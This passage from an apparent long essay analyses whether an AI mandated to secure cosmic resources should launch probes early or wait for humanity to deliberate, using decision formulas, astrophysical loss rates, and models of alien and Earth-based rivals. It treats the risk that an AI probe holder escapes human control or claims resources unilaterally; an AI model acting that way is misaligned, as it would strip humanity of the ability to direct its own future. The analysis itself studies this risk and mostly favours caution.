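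The forest example involves only one irreversible act, but *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes two in climate policy. A government that doesn't know how bad warming will be has a reason to emit less today, because it may be unable to remove the gases later. It also has a reason to spend less today on equipment that cuts emissions, because it can't recover the money if the equipment turns out to be unnecessary. The value of flexibility supports both policies, so the government has to compare the losses from emitting too much with the losses from buying equipment it didn't need.

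An AI with the mandate has the same problem. Galaxies that recede out of reach are like the gases, and launched probes are like the equipment. The prospect of learning more is a reason to avoid both losses, but the AI can't avoid both completely.

The comparison with climate policy is imperfect because a government that buys too much equipment has mainly wasted money, whereas a mistaken launch could leave the AI in control of everything people might later have wanted.

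### A test for claiming early

A first comparison needs only two numbers. The loss from waiting, L, is the fraction of cosmic resources that humanity forfeits by claiming later rather than now. The holder's answerability, h, is the probability that the holder still carries out humanity's choice when humanity makes it.

Suppose, to begin with, that the value of resources is proportional to their amount, that resources are worth nothing once people lose control of the holder, and that waiting keeps control intact. If all the resources are worth 1, claiming now has an expected value of h and waiting has a value of 1 − L. Claiming early wins only if

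h > 1 − L

In other words, the risk that the holder won't obey has to be smaller than the fraction lost by waiting.

If L is 0.00001, waiting loses 200,000 of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, and claiming early is better only if the risk of losing control is under 1 in 100,000. If L is 0.5, perhaps because a rival would take half of everything, claiming early is better as long as that risk is under one half. To decide between waiting and claiming early, an AI needs empirical estimates of how fast galaxies recede, how likely rivals are to exist, and how well people could control what it sends out.

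### Changing the assumptions

Each of the three assumptions may be wrong, and the table gives one example for each. The last two columns show the highest risk of losing control at which claiming early would still be the better choice.

| Assumption | Claiming wins if | Highest risk, L = 0.00001 | Highest risk, L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple test | h > 1 − L | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| Value grows with the square root of resources | h > √(1 − L) | 1 in 200,000 | 29% |
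| Losing control is as bad as success is good | h > 1 − L/2 | 1 in 200,000 | 25% |
| Waiting has a 10% risk of losing control | h > 0.9(1 − L) | 10% | 55% |

The square root gives diminishing returns, so each extra galaxy matters less than the one before. For someone who mainly wants a long and happy future for the people of Earth, returns would diminish much faster, and there would be little reason to risk that future for more galaxies. For goals that require almost all resources, each extra galaxy matters more than the one before. If value grew with the square of resources, a holder with only a 26% chance of obeying would be good enough when L is 0.5.

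The simple test also assumes that a disobedient holder would be no worse than leaving the galaxies empty. It would be worse if the holder filled them with suffering. Let d be how bad that outcome would be relative to the value of success. The highest acceptable risk is then L/(1 + d), so if the outcome is nine times as bad as success is good, the highest acceptable risk is a tenth of what the simple test allows.

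Waiting may carry its own risk, w, that humanity loses control of its future before it launches anything. A dictator might take over, for example, or a different AI. Claiming early then wins if

h > (1 − w)(1 − L)

When L is tiny, this becomes almost entirely a comparison of two risks of losing control. With w at 10%, the fraction lost by waiting hardly affects the answer.

This is the best argument for claiming early when few galaxies are at stake, but the same risk can also affect an early claim. A plague on Earth could kill the people who were supposed to instruct the holder as easily as people who had launched nothing. If both courses share a 10% risk of this kind, it lowers h as well and cancels out, so only the part of w that an early claim would remove counts in favour of claiming early.

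The test ignores the loss to people who want the universe untouched, which occurs at launch even if the holder is perfectly obedient. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity will decide it wants the galaxies left alone, and that in that case the launch would do damage c, expressed as a fraction of what the galaxies would be worth to a humanity that wanted them. Claiming early is then better only if h > 1 − L + c. With L at 0.00001, damage of 1 part in 100,000 would be enough to rule out an early claim.

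The AI can also choose how much to claim. W. M. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that some standard conclusions about quasi-option value need changing when people can choose how much to develop. An AI might claim only the galaxies that would otherwise be lost and leave the rest until people decide. If a disobedient holder could do nothing worse than keep those galaxies, humanity would risk only what it would have lost anyway, so even a small h would justify the claim.

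That plan depends on the failure staying small. Let s be the probability that a disobedient holder also takes everything else. The limited claim wins if

hL > (1 − h)s(1 − L)

With L at 0.00001 and s at 1%, the acceptable risk of disobedience is about 1 in 1,000. If s is 100%, the formula reduces to the simple test. The machines' ability to copy themselves and cross between galaxies is a reason to doubt that s would be small.

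### Who would use the options

So far, the test assumes that people will do something good with whatever they control. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions that assumption in a debate about human extinction. Some people argue that humanity should survive for now even if its future might be bad, because survivors could decide later to end civilization, while an extinct species can't come back. The essay replies that people in the worst futures would be the least likely to make that decision, because a society thoughtful and cooperative enough to make it probably wouldn't have become so terrible.

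The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who apply a version of this argument to space. They argue that people who would give up colonizing space for moral reasons would probably do it fairly well if they went ahead, and that most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would never consider stopping. Lukas Gloor, also quoted there, adds that things may pass a point of no return by accident, before anyone compassionate has control. He still sees some value in leaving choices to later generations, who will know more and may find new ways to reduce the remaining dangers.

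Readers disagreed about how widely the argument applies. One complained that the title would make people think option value fails in general, when the essay is about extinction. Another thought the argument for option value works best when one's own options are at stake, and didn't trust humanity to choose well even after careful thought. This reader wrote that it wouldn't be very reassuring if machines that wanted only paperclips paused to reflect on whether to make them green or blue.

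The same doubt applies to galaxies that an AI holds for later. An option is worth only what its eventual user would do with it, so the test needs another term. Let q₁ be the average value that people would get from each unit of resources after an early claim, and q₂ the value they would get after waiting. Claiming early wins if

h × q₁ > (1 − L) × q₂

If q₁ and q₂ are equal and positive, they cancel, which leaves the simple test. If they are equal and negative, the inequality for h reverses, because people who would use galaxies to do harm would do less harm with fewer galaxies.

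q₁ and q₂ could also differ, since an early claim might change who makes the final decision. A group that gained a decisive lead from the launch might listen less to everyone else, or stop deliberating sooner. If that made q₁ just 10% lower than q₂, and L were 0.00001, h would have to be above 1.11, which is impossible for a probability, so even a perfectly obedient holder wouldn't be good enough. With L at 0.5, the same 10% would raise the required h only from 0.5 to about 0.56.

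## How much is lost for each year of delay

Even if humanity has no rivals, L is above zero. While people deliberate, some galaxies recede out of reach and stars burn fuel that nobody uses. Rivals could take far more, but astronomers can measure these natural losses, so an AI with the mandate can calculate a minimum for L.

### Lives lost per second

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many potential human lives are lost when space colonization is delayed. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. Machines powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a typical estimate for the human brain is 10^17. One star could then power 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for about a century, 10^38 potential lives are lost for every century of delay, or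 roughly 10^29 a second.

He repeated the calculation for biological people, since some readers doubt that a computer could run a mind. With 10^10 people around each star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people. Each second of delay would then lose more than 10^13 potential lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

These numbers measure how much is lost by leaving stars unused, whoever controls them. An AI that put a probe at every star in the Milky Way but kept the stars in reserve would waste their light, just as an AI that stayed at home would. Claiming early does more good in distant galaxies, because people would probably have made up their minds before the probes arrived. A probe that leaves 10,000 years sooner arrives at least 10,000 years sooner, and a radio message with people's decision could arrive before it.

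Bostrom concluded that someone who wants the greatest total of worthwhile lives should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, so such a person should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. At that rate, it would be worth taking ten years to check the probes if the checks lowered the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million.

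The two results are consistent because the waste and the risk both apply to the same enormous future. A one-in-a-million chance of losing all of it is far worse than losing 10^29 lives to each second of delay, however intolerable that sounds. Comparing the two means dividing the yearly loss by the total, and in *The precipice* Ord rejects haste because that share is so small.

### The share that recedes each year

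That share follows from the size of the reachable universe. Its radius, measured in today's distances, is 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the volume lost is about three times the fraction of the radius lost:

ΔV/V ≈ 3 × Δr/r = 3 / 16.5 billion

The loss is one part in 5.5 billion a year, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. It would take 50 million years to lose the first 1%. After a billion years about 20% would be gone, and after ten billion years about 80%.

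The inner sphere, from which a probe could still send a message back to Earth, shrinks by the same fraction each year. It contains about 2 billion galaxies and loses one every two or three years.

Ord finds that the proportion lost per year of delay is nearly the same for any steady speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. A small increase in speed can therefore offset a very long delay. Raising a ship's steady speed from 50% to 51% of light speed would increase the reachable volume by about 6%, enough to offset roughly 300 million years of waiting. Ord makes the same comparison for safety and quality. A year of delay would offset its own loss if it improved the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion, or made what people did with each galaxy better by that fraction.

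How much delay loses depends on dark energy, which cosmologists describe with a number called w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If its density stays constant, w is −1. Ord wrote in 2021 that measurements put w within about 10% of that value. If w is between −1 and −1/3, space keeps accelerating and the reachable universe stays finite. If w is above −1/3, a ship could eventually reach an unlimited number of galaxies, so waiting would put none out of range. If w is below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms. Time might then end at a definite date, and a civilization would have good reason to be less patient.

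Ord's condition for an event horizon is correct, and the stricter one in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, that the expansion must become at least exponential, is unnecessary. Measured in today's distances, light released now can cover c∫dt/a(t), where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space at time t. The integral is finite even if a(t) grows only as the square of time, much more slowly than exponentially. So the yearly loss would not vanish just because dark energy is slightly weaker than expected.

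### How long the stars last

Heavy stars have more fuel than light ones but burn it much faster. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, uses a rule of thumb for how long a star burns hydrogen in its core, the longest stage of its life. A star with M times the Sun's mass lasts about 10 billion years × M^−2.5, which gives these lifetimes:

| Mass (Sun = 1) | Time burning hydrogen | Share used up in a 10,000-year delay |
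|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 million years | 1 in 3,200 |
| 2 | 1.8 billion years | 1 in 180,000 |
| 1 | 10 billion years | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.5 | 57 billion years | 1 in 5.7 million |
| 0.2 | 560 billion years | 1 in 56 million |

Small stars may last even longer than the table suggests. Adams and Laughlin calculate in *A Dying Universe* that a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass burns for about 10 trillion years, roughly 700 times the present age of the universe. The smallest stars mix their contents thoroughly, so they can use nearly all their hydrogen, while the Sun can use only what is near its core. Small stars are also by far the most common, and Adams and Laughlin estimate that about 80% of all stars ever formed have barely begun to age.

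Bright, short-lived stars lose the largest share of their fuel during a delay, but most of them are out of reach even without one. Even at the speed of light, probes would need 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies. Every heavy star now shining in the more distant half will have burned out long before a probe could arrive, even one launched today. New stars will have formed in the meantime, and star formation will continue for at least another trillion years.

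Stars also radiate away very little of their mass. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate that a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its whole life. A sufficiently advanced civilization might extract energy from the rest. Ord points out that matter spiralling into a black hole can give off 5.7% of its mass as light, over 80 times as much as the star releases by shining. For a civilization able to do this, a Sun-like star that burned unused for 10,000 years would lose less than a billionth of its value.

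Some matter does become permanently unavailable for building. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the material that goes into new stars ends up in black holes, where people could still tap its energy. A galaxy like the Milky Way forms roughly one solar mass of new stars a year, so it loses only about two ten-trillionths of its stars' total mass this way annually. A civilization that wanted to prevent even this loss could scatter dust in gas clouds to make them break up into smaller stars.

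### A billionth a year

If people could use only starlight, a Sun-like star would lose about one ten-billionth of its value each year. Including the loss from galaxies receding out of range, the total would be about three ten-billionths a year. If people could also use matter, the total would be close to Ord's figure of two ten-billionths.

Christiano's rough estimate of a billionth of the value per year is a few times higher. He gave it in passing and did not show a calculation, but Bostrom's exchange rate implies nearly the same number, since 1% spread over 10 million years is a billionth a year. For a decision about launching probes, the difference between the estimates hardly matters:

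| Length of delay | Loss at Ord's rate | Loss at Christiano's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1 in 170 million | 1 in 33 million |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If people deliberated for 10,000 years, they would lose one part in 100,000 at Christiano's rate. By the test h > 1 − L, an early claim would then be better only if the risk of disobedience were below 1 in 100,000. If people needed only 30 years, the risk would have to be below 1 in 33 million.

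The AI could reasonably point out that these are averages over the whole reachable universe, and that some resources disappear faster. A galaxy right at the edge will be out of reach next year. But only a probe travelling at almost the speed of light could save that galaxy, and any real probe launched today would already be too late. Galaxies at the edge of a slower probe's range are easier to save, but they are fewer and make up a similarly tiny share of everything that probe could reach.

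### Using resources later, when the universe is colder

Most unused matter keeps well, and some physicists and philosophers have argued that it even becomes more useful with age. Computers have to erase information to correct errors and to make room in memory. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit requires at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant of nature. The colder the surroundings, the more bits a civilization can erase with the same amount of energy.

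The coldest large-scale surroundings available are usually in empty space, where radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps the temperature at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This radiation cools as space expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years its temperature will have fallen to around 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero and will fall no further. A unit of energy saved until then could be used to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it could today.

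Sandberg and colleagues call the strategy of waiting for the cold "aestivation", after animals that sleep through hot summers. A civilization would expand early, secure raw materials, and then stay dormant for a very long time. They suggest this might be why nobody has seen aliens. The wait might not bother the civilization's members, because minds running on computers could pause and experience no delay.

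The full gain would be hard to achieve. In the most extreme case, a civilization the size of a supercluster would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to escape. Sandberg and colleagues think it more realistic to run the computers at a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, a temperature the background radiation will reach in about 270 billion years. This would still give nearly 300 million times as many erasures per unit of energy as is possible today.

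Aestivation resembles what the AI in the example plans to do, but a civilization that aestivates has already decided that it wants computation and has solved its problems of internal coordination. Humanity has done neither. If the comparison held, step 3 would be better than harmless, because leaving the resources unused would increase their value. The argument for aestivation also makes distant galaxies less important. By the same calculation, the mass of the Earth alone, used in the cold era, could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe could power now. Someone who only wanted a vast amount of computation could get it by waiting at home, although Sandberg and colleagues warn that this would be risky if other civilizations were expanding.

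Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the claim that waiting helps. They argue that erasing a bit uses up order, not energy, because clearing one random bit makes something else more disordered by the same amount. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed if the disorder has to go into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of other things that can absorb it, such as hot and cold objects that have not yet reached the same temperature. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and put the disorder into the cold object. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two objects are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the background radiation.

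On their account, a civilization gains nothing by waiting until it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up, so that everything it owns has settled at one temperature. Only after that does the cold outside become its remaining resource. If its matter is at temperature T_R and the radiation is at T, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

This comes to 6.7 when the matter is 10 times as hot as the radiation. It rises to 992, about 150 times as large, if the civilization waits until the matter is 1,000 times as hot. The waiting strategy of Sandberg and colleagues therefore works, but only at the very end.

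Bennett and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, although their model is simple and they acknowledge that a more realistic treatment of the radiation might undermine both sides. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized the original reasoning fairly. Their correction doesn't support leaving space alone, however, because a cooling universe gives a civilization an extra reason to control as much matter as possible, including matter that would otherwise be useless. They point out that a civilization whose own matter had all settled at one temperature could still trap some of the colder background radiation in a large box. An engine running between the warm matter and the cold box could power more erasures until the two reached the same temperature. The civilization could repeat this as long as it could find matter to build more boxes.

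Both sides therefore give a civilization reasons to claim a great deal, but they disagree about when it should start using what it claims. The radiation cools by less than one part in a million in 10,000 years, so an AI that let people deliberate for that long before launching anything would lose almost none of the benefit under either argument.

### Gathering stars before they separate

Hooper proposes a more active way to save resources. A civilization could bring distant stars home to the Local Group before the expansion of space made that impossible. It would surround each star with collectors and use the star's own energy to push it. If all the energy went into motion, the star's speed after a time Δt would be

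v = √(2LΔt/M)

where L, in this formula only, is the star's power output and M is its mass. A star like the Sun would reach about 1.2% of the speed of light after a billion years.

Nobody knows how to do this. Mirrors that reflected the star's light in one direction would bring it to only about 20 kilometres a second in the same time. To go faster, the civilization would have to expel part of that star or another as propellant, and Hooper doesn't explain how. The best candidates have 0.2 to 1 times the Sun's mass. Lighter stars are mostly too dim to accelerate quickly enough, and heavier ones mostly burn out on the way.

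Hooper calculates that a civilization starting now, and moving its ships and stars at up to a tenth of light speed, could gather suitable stars from about 160 million light years away. At a hundredth of light speed, the range falls to about 65 million light years. At the higher speed, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight 30 billion years from now as it would otherwise. The gathered stars would also stay within reach of messages from Earth, unlike galaxies that a probe had only occupied.

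This does favour starting early, because every star has to be collected while there is still time to bring it back, but the time available is billions of years. A delay of 10,000 years would put ships travelling at a tenth of light speed 1,000 light years behind. If their range is 160 million light years, they would lose about one part in 50,000 of the volume they could have reached. By this rough calculation, people who want to gather stars lose several times more by waiting than Ord's rate implies, though still very little.

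An AI with the mandate couldn't begin gathering matter on its own initiative. Moving a star uses energy that later generations might have wanted for something else, and it takes the star's home galaxy apart. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization able to convert mass into energy and reach its targets at the speed of light could collect around 2,700 times the mass of a typical supercluster, but only by using up more than 92% of the mass within its reach. They think gas and dark matter may be unusable as fuel, which would cut the yield roughly a hundredfold.

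### Who should care about one part in 100,000

A total utilitarian has the strongest reason to care about the loss from delay, but only when speed doesn't affect the chance of success. By Bostrom's lower estimate, a one-second delay loses more potential lives than there are people on Earth. If the AI could bring settlement forward by one second without adding any risk, a total utilitarian should accept great sacrifices by everyone now living. But they should also accept a delay of millions of years if it would make the outcome slightly safer, because losing one part in 100,000 of the cosmos matters far more than anything that affects only the present generation, but far less than even a small chance of losing the rest.

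The result would be the same if we totalled beauty, knowledge or friendship instead of happiness, as long as more is always better and a good thing counts as much in a billion years as it does today.

Other people hold the person-affecting view that a decision can harm only those who exist now or will exist regardless. On this view, the lives that nobody will live in a lost galaxy are no loss. Bostrom notes that speed could still matter a great deal to people who hold it, because faster technological progress might keep people now alive from dying of old age. Roughly 60 million people die each year, more than 0.7% of the population, so a year's delay in curing ageing would be, proportionally, millions of times worse than a year's delay in reaching galaxies. But an AI could help develop the medicine without sending out probes, and distant galaxies would matter to people with this view only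 if they expected to live long enough to use them.

If a benefit counts for 1% less with each year that it lies in the future, one that arrives 10,000 years late keeps less than 10^−43 of its value, whereas without discounting only one part in 100,000 would be lost. But Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so anything people did there would be worth almost nothing at the same discount rate. People who discount this way therefore have a reason to use the solar system quickly, but not to care about other galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues expect long-lived civilizations to discount very little, partly because they would face fewer dangers that might stop them from enjoying a later reward.

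A loss of one part in 100,000 matters even less to someone who thinks each additional resource adds less value than the last. It matters less still to people who value a single connected civilization, because they would gain little from galaxies that will eventually lose contact with one another. The Local Group will stay together whatever happens, and its small stars will shine for trillions of years. Even a tiny loss would defeat the goal of bringing life to every galaxy humanity could ever have reached, but that goal is already impossible because three galaxies a year have been moving out of reach since long before anyone could build a rocket.

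A few people would welcome the delay. Some expect settlement to spread suffering and would prefer to have fewer galaxies within reach. Others want the universe left untouched, and humanity's probes can never reach a galaxy once it has crossed the horizon.

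## Whether someone else would take the resources first

A rival could raise L far above the natural losses, depending on where the rival starts. Other civilizations, if there are any, are probably hundreds of millions of light years away and may have been expanding for billions of years. Another 10,000 years of human deliberation would hardly change how much they leave for humanity. But a rival group on Earth could send probes to much of the reachable universe in one round of launches.

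### Why humanity looks early

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) give the best-known estimate of when humanity might meet another civilization. They start by asking why humans are here already. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long. If life can arise around those stars, most of it should appear in the distant future.

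The puzzle gets worse if evolution has to pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing advanced life. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

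Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early arrival by a deadline. They suppose that some civilizations, which they call "grabby", spread quickly, keep and visibly change whatever they reach, and leave no room for newcomers. Once grabby civilizations have filled the universe, no young civilization can arise in empty space, so one that sees an empty sky must have arisen before then.

In their model, the chance that an expanding civilization has started in a given region by time t is (t/k)^n, as long as no other has got there first. Each one then spreads at speed s until it meets another. They estimate the three parameters as follows:

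- The power n comes from Earth's history. Hard steps that all happen to succeed in time are, on average, evenly spaced, however difficult each one was. Earth has about 5.4 billion habitable years in total. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years in, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests four. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.
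- The timescale k comes from today's date, which they treat as a random draw from the dates at which expanding civilizations start. Humanity doesn't have to expand for this to work. They compare it to guessing a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping.
- The speed s comes from the empty sky. Slow expansion would produce patches in the sky much larger than the full moon. Fast expansion gives little warning, because the probes arrive soon after the light. Since nobody has seen such patches, Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding civilizations travel at more than half the speed of light.

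On these estimates, such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Even 30 million galaxies is only 0.15% of the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable. If Hanson and colleagues are right, humanity will never have the other 99.85%, whether it launches tomorrow or in 10,000 years. This loss isn't part of L, because waiting doesn't cause it. People who want the universe left untouched wouldn't get their wish either. If humanity stayed at home, it could preserve only its own region, and only until other civilisations arrived.

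### What a delay would lose to distant neighbours

A simplified case shows how little the launch date matters. Ignore the expansion of space, and suppose that humanity's probes and a neighbour's probes travel at the same speed v and would meet T years after a human launch today. If humanity leaves δ years late, the neighbour gets further before they meet. The border moves towards Earth by vδ/2, half the distance a probe covers during the delay, because the two fronts share the remaining gap equally. Humanity's territory would have had a radius of vT, so the radius shrinks by a fraction δ/(2T). If there are neighbours on every side, the volume shrinks by about three times that fraction:

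L ≈ 3δ/(2T)

If the two sides meet after 500 million years and the delay is 10,000 years, L is about 3 parts in 100,000. The speed cancels out, and the neighbour's head start affects L only by changing when the two sides meet.

Hanson and colleagues give numbers for a scenario with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light. There is a 1% chance of a meeting within 19 million years, a 25% chance within about 490 million, and a 75% chance within 2.2 billion. The formula gives these losses:

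| Time until the meeting | 30-year delay | 10,000-year delay | 1-million-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 million years | 1 in 420,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 8% |
| 500 million years | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 33,000 | 0.3% |
| 2.2 billion years | 1 in 49 million | 1 in 150,000 | 0.07% |

In the middle row, waiting 10,000 years loses about three times as much to neighbours as to natural causes at Christiano's rate. The two losses total 4 parts in 100,000, so an early claim would be better only if the risk that its holder disobeys were below 1 in 25,000. The top row probably overstates the loss, because it is calculated as if neighbours on every side were as close as the nearest one.

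An AI might worry more about a civilization that is about to arrive. In the same scenario, if the chance of a meeting grows in proportion to time over the first 19 million years, the chance of a meeting within 10,000 years is about 1 in 190,000. A civilization that close would already have taken nearly everything around the Milky Way, so launching now would save very little.

### If astronomers found a neighbour

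Astronomers might one day see a civilization 3 billion light years away, just beginning to spread. Its light would have taken well over two billion years to reach Earth, and the civilization would have kept expanding during that time. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2017) calculates how much would be left for the observers if they launched immediately. He assumes that both sides expand at the same speed and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. The border between them is a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the civilization that started later.

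His formula gives these results for that distance:

| Speed of both sides (share of light speed) | Part of its own range that the younger side keeps | The same territory as a share of everything within reach at light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 4% |
| 75% | 16% | 7% |
| 90% | 6% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Faster ships let the younger side travel farther, but they also increase the distance the older side covered before anyone on Earth saw it. Above about three-quarters of light speed, the older side's advantage grows faster than the younger side's range. With two such neighbours, humanity would run into one or the other in every direction if they appeared at right angles in the sky, each 3 billion light years away, and everyone's ships travelled faster than 76% of light speed.

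Discovering a neighbour with such a long lead would be bad news for anyone who hoped to settle the whole reachable universe, but it would hardly make the launch more urgent, because waiting another 10,000 years would lengthen that lead by less than one part in 200,000. The discovery would matter more for choosing which galaxies to claim. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, advises a civilization that expects rivals to concentrate on distances close to the typical spacing between civilizations. Nearer galaxies will probably still be free later, though there are fewer of them, and someone else will probably have taken those farther away. An AI that feared aliens could therefore claim a band of contested galaxies and leave the rest alone, but only if its probes stopped where it told them to.

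### How much to trust the estimates

The reasoning behind these dates is open to several objections, the most basic of which concerns the hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the assumptions that led scientists to propose these steps, and offers an alternative in which evolution was more likely to produce beings like humans. It doesn't claim to have refuted the older model. But without several hard steps, humanity's arrival looks much less surprising, so there is less need for a deadline to explain it.

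The speed estimate depends on expanding civilizations being easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machines might spread without doing anything astronomers would notice. Armstrong and Sandberg also thought that taking the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes might be subtle. In that case, they say, we can't infer anything about speed from the empty sky, and astronomers should search for faint circular borders.

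Their picture also makes humanity's surroundings unusual. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that if most regions of space are already occupied, an empty region like ours conflicts with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. The fact that a civilization can only arise in an empty region may resolve this conflict. Searches of distant galaxies could test the idea.

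*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models how probes spread without using hard steps. It gives every galaxy the same constant chance of starting an expansion, from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. With probes at a tenth of light speed, half the universe would be full today if only one galaxy in a million had ever started an expansion. With probes close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough. The filled fraction is 1 − e^(−x), where x is proportional to the rate at which expansions start. Half the universe is full when x is 0.69, and 99.9% is full when x is 6.9. A tenfold increase in the rate is therefore enough to go from half full to almost completely full, and nobody knows the rate to within many powers of ten.

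What people should infer from being in an empty region depends on anthropic reasoning, the study of what follows from the fact that one exists to ask the question. One approach is to reason as if one were picked at random from everyone who actually exists. Kipping finds that this gives people little reason to think the universe is mostly empty rather than mostly full, because in both cases people like us would find themselves in an empty part. The self-indication assumption instead favours universes that contain more observers like us. In his model, this points to a universe that is about 63% full, where civilizations arise often but still have room to develop. He adds that no definitive theory settles the matter.

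Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, find that the self-indication assumption also lowers the expected speed of expansion. It divides the prior probability of each speed v by v³, because slower expansion leaves more room for civilizations like ours. If top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed were equally likely before this adjustment, the odds afterward favour the slower speed by 729 to 1. Hanson and colleagues, by contrast, infer fast expansion from the empty sky. Olson and Ord find that a thorough search that detected no expanding civilizations would push the estimated speed back up.

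These disagreements greatly affect how many galaxies humanity can eventually have, but they matter much less for when it should launch. If no rivals are within reach, a delay loses only the galaxies that recede out of reach and the fuel burnt in the meantime. If expanding civilizations fill half the universe, the delay still loses only about δ/T of what humanity could have had. The loss would be large only if the neighbours were extraordinarily close. We see no sign of them, which is evidence against that, though weaker evidence if they are quiet.

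### Rivals who start from Earth

The calculation is very different when a competitor starts from the same solar system. That competitor may be only months or years ahead, and it would be heading for the same galaxies.

A small group wouldn't need many resources either. Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour figure is for the Sun's full output, but the group could use a small part of that for longer. With a millionth of the power from the solar collectors they describe, it could collect enough energy in 56 years to launch probes at half the speed of light to all 116 million galaxies in range. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest aiming at clusters of galaxies instead and spreading out from there, which could cut the energy needed a hundredfold or more. A hundredfold cut would shorten the 56 years to about seven months.

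These times assume that the 30-gram payload works. With a 500-tonne payload, the group would need 938 million years to reach all the galaxies directly. But it could still launch one probe in about four years, and that probe could build collectors in its new galaxy and launch others from there.

Restraint is much harder to maintain than expansion because it requires everyone able to launch to hold back. Olson and Ord point out that a single actor would only have to launch the first spacecraft to start a wave of settlement in every direction, and might end up with thousands of superclusters. Armstrong and Sandberg list several kinds of people who might want to go: total utilitarians, space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and criminals or persecuted minorities who want to escape. As the energy available to everyone grows, more of these groups could launch. Olson adds that even a species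 of monks with no interest in worldly gain might accidentally build a superintelligent AI that expanded anyway.

If a rival reached every galaxy during the pause and could hold them all, L would be close to 1. The AI should multiply that loss by the probability that this happens. A 1% chance over a 30-year pause gives an L of 0.01, which is about 330,000 times the natural loss over those years at Christiano's rate. Claiming early would then be better if the risk of a disobedient holder were below 1%.

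The risk that a rival would take the resources first is the strongest argument for hurrying. But the test compares launching now only with doing nothing to stop the rival, and an AI that can watch the solar system has other choices, such as helping governments inspect launchers. It may also have more time than it thinks, because the first ship to leave isn't always the first to arrive.

### Why the richer side usually wins

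Sandberg studies what happens when two groups from the same civilization race for the universe. He assumes that they can convert matter into energy perfectly and that nobody can profitably take a place once someone else holds it. Suppose a group builds a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to power them. Ignoring all losses, the probes reach a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²)

If two groups build the same mass of probes, but one has twice the resources, the richer group can put more energy into each probe. If the poorer group turns 80% of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, its probes travel at 60% of light speed. The richer group needs only 40% of its resources for the same mass of probes, so its probes travel at 92% of light speed and would reach Andromeda about 1.4 million years sooner. Sandberg concludes that the side with more resources can beat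 the other everywhere, if it can see what the other is doing.

The weaker side could give up most destinations and send a few very fast probes to the best ones. If the stronger side noticed, it could shift resources and win those too. The weaker side therefore has good reason to be secretive and unpredictable.

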